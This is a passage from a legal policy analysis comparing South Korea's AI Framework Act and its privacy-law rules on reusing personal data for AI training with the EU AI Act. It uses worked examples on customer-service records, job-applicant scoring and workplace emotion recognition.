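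The new law keeps the three conditions and the requirement of prior approval, so the difficulties KLRI identified remain. It also keeps Koh's shorter review for similar projects. BKL explains that approval does not automatically free a company from the rest of the privacy law. The PIPC must decide in each case which protections to lift, such as the limits on processing sensitive information. Riskier projects need a formal risk assessment before the review, and the PIPC publishes a summary of it afterwards.

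The PIPC must also supervise the projects it approves and stop all processing if the company obtained approval dishonestly, no longer meets the conditions, can clearly no longer achieve its purpose, or fails to start within six months without good reason. The six-month deadline discourages companies from collecting approvals for projects they may never begin.

Shin & Kim call this a "de facto permission regime". Shortly before the final vote, Kyoungsic Min argued in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* that it moves the decision from accountable companies to the regulator and raises the question of who supervises the regulator. Publication partly addresses this, because outsiders can see who applied and what the PIPC considered. But it comes after the decision, and the procedure BKL describes has no step for the people whose data would be used to object beforehand.

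Much of the detail depends on the enforcement decree. The PIPC published a draft on 23 November 2026 and is taking comments until 4 January 2027, according to the news agency Newspim (2026). The newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reports that the draft would require companies to name a person responsible for the data and to destroy the data once they no longer need it.

The law covers only the reuse of data that a company has already collected lawfully. BKL notes that collecting new data and giving data to another company need separate legal analysis, so a developer that gathers text from across the internet to build a general-purpose model would gain little from the law. KLRI criticised the EU's sandbox rule for a similar limitation.

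### An example: customer-service records

Suppose an online retailer has five years of recorded calls and chat transcripts, which it collected to handle orders and complaints. It wants to use them to train a model that suggests replies to its staff. The records contain names, addresses and voices, and some customers mention illnesses.

In the EU, the retailer would probably rely on legitimate interests. It would have to show that it needs the personal data, that its interest outweighs the customers' rights, and that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It would also need an additional legal ground to use the information about illnesses, because that is health data. The retailer could start without anyone's approval, but it would bear the risk of misjudging these questions. The sandbox in Article 59 is unlikely to help, since better customer service for a shop is not among the public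 interests it covers.

Singapore's business-improvement exception fits this project well, because the model would improve an existing service. The retailer must first ask whether it could train on transcripts with the names and addresses replaced, because if it could, the exception would not apply to the original transcripts. The exception is more likely to apply to the original recordings, since disguising a voice may also remove the tone that shows a customer is upset.

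From March 2027, a Korean retailer would face the same question about disguised data, but it would have to convince the PIPC before training. It would also need a better reason than faster service. BKL advises companies to identify a specific social value, such as protecting users or improving accessibility, and not to rely on business efficiency alone. A model that warns staff when a caller seems to be the victim of a scam would be more likely to be approved than one that only shortens calls. The retailer might also need a risk assessment because of the health information. The approval would not cover giving the recordings to an outside AI company for that company's own models.

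## How Korea's law differs from the EU AI Act

Korea's AI Framework Act shares the EU AI Act's risk-based approach. However, it bans no uses of AI, sets much lower fines and places many duties on different companies than the EU Act does. It is almost fully in force, whereas the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has postponed the EU's main high-risk rules. The table shows the EU timetable as of early December 2026 and the closest Korean rules.

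| EU AI Act | Applies from | AI Framework Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | None |
| General-purpose AI models (Articles 51–55) | 2 August 2025 | Safety duties for very large systems (Article 32) |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Notice and labelling (Article 31) |
| New bans on sexual content (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | None |
| High-risk AI in sensitive fields (Article 6, Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | High-impact AI (Articles 33–35) |
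| High-risk AI in regulated products (Article 6, Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | High-impact AI (Articles 33–35), with exemptions |

Providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output as synthetic, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* ("EU AI Act enforcement begins in earnest"; 이 and 남, 2026) reported that Korean industry expected little extra effect at home.

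### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. A company cannot make a banned use legal by testing or documenting it well. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the two new bans cover selling the systems, putting them into service and using them. Both the developer and the user can therefore break the law.

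The AI Framework Act has no list of banned AI practices like the EU AI Act's. The MSIT originally wanted the law to include a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. Park recounts that civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed this principle, and the National Assembly removed it. But the groups did not get the EU-style bans they had asked for.

Other Korean laws can still prohibit particular uses of AI. For example, making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is a crime. The gap matters more for practices that no other statute covers, because the MSIT cannot stop a company merely for using AI in a way that the EU would ban.

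### High-risk and high-impact AI

Besides AI in regulated products, the EU's high-risk category covers eight sensitive fields (Annex III). The Korean Act lists ten (Article 2(4)), but several are narrower. FPF's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* shows that Korea covers biometric data only in criminal investigations and arrests, while the EU lists biometrics as a separate field. Korea's entry on education stops at secondary school, but the EU's includes vocational training. The EU also lists migration and the courts. Korea has no separate entry for either, although its entry on decisions by public bodies may cover some of the same systems.

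The MSIT's guideline narrows the Korean category further. Under the guideline, the category includes fully automated hiring and self-driving cars that need no human driver in defined conditions, but Park finds that it excludes most uses in which a person makes the final decision. The ministry has said that few existing systems other than such cars qualify and that the rules target future risks. The EU's high-risk category does not require full automation. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting files, unless it profiles people.

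Both laws require risk management, human oversight and documentation. Article 34 of the Korean Act also calls for plans to protect users and to explain the AI's results and main criteria, as far as technically feasible. The EU adds requirements on data quality, automatic logs, accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 10, 12 and 15). Before selling a high-risk system, an EU provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. A Korean company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact and may ask the MSIT to confirm its decision (Article 33).

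The laws differ most in whom they protect. The EU Act divides duties between the provider of an AI system and the organisation that uses it (the deployer), and aims to protect the people the system affects. The Korean Act mostly protects "users", defined as those who receive an AI product or service. According to Park, the MSIT's guidelines treat a hospital that buys diagnostic AI, or a company that buys hiring software, as a user. The developer and any reseller must therefore protect the hospital or company, but the Act gives patients and job applicants little direct protection.

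Park attributes this to the ministry's attempt to ease the burden on industry without amending the statute. If every business that used high-impact AI had duties, the Act would regulate much of the economy. The ministry therefore took these businesses out of the regulated group and moved their duties to developers and resellers. But a developer often cannot supervise a system after selling it, and a small reseller has even less control over a large customer.

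One reply to Park is that the guidelines recommend that companies also consider affected people. Another is that sector-specific laws may already protect patients or passengers. Park answers that the recommendation has no clear basis in the statute, and that courts need not follow the ministry's reading. The government has accepted part of the criticism. In its action plan, the national AI strategy council tells the MSIT to replace "user" with "affected person" and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Park took part in the council's work, so the plan is not independent support for the argument.

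The two laws also differ on which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Article 22 of the EU AI Act requires every non-EU provider of high-risk AI to appoint one in the EU. Article 36 of the Korean Act requires one only from larger companies, such as those with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won or an average of at least a million Korean users, and from companies that the MSIT has already fined.

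### Very large models

Both laws use training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a sign of how capable it might be. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a piece of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about:

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

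This is just above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Korea's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> is ten times higher, so to reach it the model would need, for example, ten times as many parameters with the same amount of data.

The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (Articles 51 and 52). In Korea, a system must reach the threshold and also meet the enforcement decree's two other conditions (Article 24), so the rule does not cover a dangerous system trained with less computation. But the Korean rule can apply to any AI system, including one with a single purpose.

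All providers of general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with limited exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Article 32 of the Korean Act requires companies to manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the MSIT. The Act has no separate duties for smaller general-purpose models. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model reached the threshold for Article 32, and only a few American ones were likely to.

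The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes computing thresholds and has criticised the Act's paperwork. One problem with thresholds is that training is no longer the only source of capability. Park notes that computation at the time of use now matters as much, because a model can improve its answer by reasoning for longer. The main argument for thresholds is that a developer can calculate training computation before release, when nobody knows exactly what the model can do. Korea's two extra conditions make the rule less dependent on computation but also make it harder to predict which systems it covers.

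### Subordinate rules

The Commission can use delegated acts to update the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold, within the limits described earlier. According to White & Case, the AI Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the EU AI Act where laws on particular products already contain equivalent AI requirements.

Korea made a similar choice in its enforcement decree. Makers of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws for their own industries. The Korean government also has more freedom to widen its law, because it can add whole fields by decree, while the European Commission can only add uses within existing fields.

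Below the decree, the MSIT issues notices and guidelines. Article 34(2) lets the minister set out detailed measures for high-impact AI and recommend that companies follow them. This resembles the EU's use of technical standards, which are voluntary but give companies an accepted way to show compliance. In both places, the details have been late. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026) ("regulating even in-house AI?") reported in October that the MSIT had published drafts in March and July but had still not issued its notices on high-impact AI and very large systems. The EU gave companies more time, but the Korean duties were already in force.

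### Penalties and the grace period

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. Under Article 101, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

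The maximum fine under Article 43 of the Korean Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's maximum of €35 million is roughly 1,700 times as much. The MSIT can impose a fine directly for failing to tell users about AI or failing to appoint a required domestic representative. For other duties, including risk management for high-impact AI, it must first order the company to correct or stop the violation, and can fine the company only if it disobeys. Such an order could cost a company far more than the fine if the company had to suspend a popular service.

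The grace period lasts at least a year from 22 January 2026, so the MSIT has not yet begun to impose fines. The delay gives companies time to learn the rules, but it also lets them break the notice requirement without being fined. In the EU, fines for breaching most high-risk duties cannot apply before December 2027 either. Enforcement differs most for banned practices, for which large fines are already possible in the EU.

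### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company develops a program that scores CVs, a reseller supplies it to an employer, and the employer interviews the highest-scoring applicants.

In the EU, the program is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment and the program profiles people. The developer must meet the technical requirements and complete a conformity assessment before selling the program. The reseller mainly has to check that the program has the correct marking and documents. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that the employer is using AI to help choose among them (Article 26). A rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation under Article 86. Most private employers do not have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights, because Article 27 applies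 mainly to public bodies and certain services. The developer's and employer's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027.

Hiring is a high-impact field in Korea, but the guideline covers fully automated hiring, so a program that only advises a recruiter may fall outside it. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, argued at a seminar in November that the law needs clearer criteria for such cases. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("how far does high-impact AI extend?") (김, 2026) reports that Kang said companies must examine how much an AI score affected the result, even if an employee made the decision.

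If the program automatically rejected everyone below a certain score, it would probably be high-impact. Park uses a similar example to show who would have duties:

| | EU AI Act | AI Framework Act, as the MSIT reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full high-risk duties | High-impact duties |
| Reseller | Lighter duties | High-impact duties |
| Employer | Duties as deployer | Protected user |
| Applicant | Protected person | No direct protection |

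The developer or reseller would have to tell the employer that the product uses AI, which the employer already knows, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the applicant. Only Article 35 centres on affected people, and it requires companies only to "endeavor" to carry out an impact assessment. Korea's privacy law offers some protection by letting people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions that use their personal information.

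### Emotion recognition at work

A call centre might use software that analyses its employees' voices to estimate how angry or bored they are, and reports the results to their managers.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban does not cover software that detects tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state. It also does not cover software that reads only the text of employees' messages, because text is not biometric data, but such software could be high-risk if the employer uses it to monitor performance. A system that infers emotions from the voices of a call centre's customers, rather than its employees, is high-risk but not banned.

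Under the Korean Act, the call centre can use the software. Its effects determine whether it is high-impact. The biometric data field does not apply because this is not a criminal investigation. The field for important evaluations of individuals might apply if the reports influenced dismissals, but Kang notes that the law is unclear about personnel decisions other than hiring. If the software is neither high-impact nor generative, the Act's main duties do not apply. The privacy law governs the recordings either way.

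A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly affected job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("from managing high-risk AI to relaxing labels"; 안, 2026) describes this and eight other amendment bills from the summer of 2026. Under Jeon's bill, the call centre's software would be more likely to need risk management and human oversight, but it would remain legal.

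### Legal certainty, liability and scope

Lawyers and companies complain that the Korean Act does not clearly identify whom it regulates. Kang's main example is a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and therefore has no duties as an AI business operator. It might then not tell applicants about the AI, which would make it harder for them to challenge a refusal. Kang wants the law to rule out this reading, but does not claim that the bank is exempt.

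The Federation of Korean Industries, which wants certainty for a different reason, asked the MSIT in October for nineteen changes, including a clear exemption for in-house AI that is not high-impact. It also wants a company that turns ordinary software into high-impact AI to take over the duty to manage the risk. These requests are compatible with Kang's, since the law could keep the duties for a bank's loan software and impose none for an internal program that summarises documents. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at Hwawoo, already reads the Act this way for office tools. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) ("draw your company's AI map"), Lee writes that a company does not become an AI business operator merely because its employees summarise documents with AI, but a shop does if it offers customers a chatbot based on another company's model.

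Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the November seminar that Korea's Act does not adequately divide responsibility between developers and operators or explain how victims can obtain compensation. An AI agent may take many steps before anyone notices an error, so Jeong wants companies to keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct what happened. This partly answers the complaint about paperwork, but it justifies only records that would help after an accident. Jeong also wants lawmakers to assess the costs of new rules before adding them. The EU AI Act also leaves compensation largely to other laws, but the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software.

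Civil society groups such as Minbyun, an association of lawyers, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy think that the Act covers too little and that its penalties come too late. The Act gives a job applicant or a monitored employee few rights against the company using the AI, which supports their argument about scope. Their argument about penalties is also strong for high-impact AI, because a company can be fined only after it has violated the Act, received an order and disobeyed that order. The government answers that the Act should impose only the minimum regulation necessary, and that broad duties could slow down AI in every industry. But this does not explain why an employer should be able to use AI to reject applicants without telling them.

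More amendments are likely. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy council decided that the government should generally revise the AI Framework Act and other existing laws before creating new ones, according to ZDNet Korea.

### KLRI's work on these differences

Of the five points, KLRI deals most directly with subordinate rules. Its 2024 report covers the EU's delegated acts, and Jung's 2025 seminar talk covered the draft Korean rules. On high-risk AI, the 2024 summary introduces the EU's risk-based structure and the 2025 report discusses tests in real-world conditions, but neither report's summary compares the EU category with Korea's high-impact AI. The 2025 report discusses general-purpose AI in connection with training data, not computing thresholds. Neither summary discusses the EU's list of bans or compares the two laws' fines. KLRI has translated whatever Korean provisions exist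 on these subjects, but the translations contain no evaluation.

There is little evidence that KLRI influenced Korea's law. Its 2024 report came five days after the final vote. Its proposal to balance promotion and regulation resembles the law, but the MSIT had already described its own bill in those terms. Park discusses the ministry, legislators, civil society groups, companies and academics as the key players, but not KLRI. Officials may still have used advice from KLRI's earlier meetings or from the November forum. Showing this would require more specific evidence than a shared aim, such as a provision that was changed after KLRI recommended the change.
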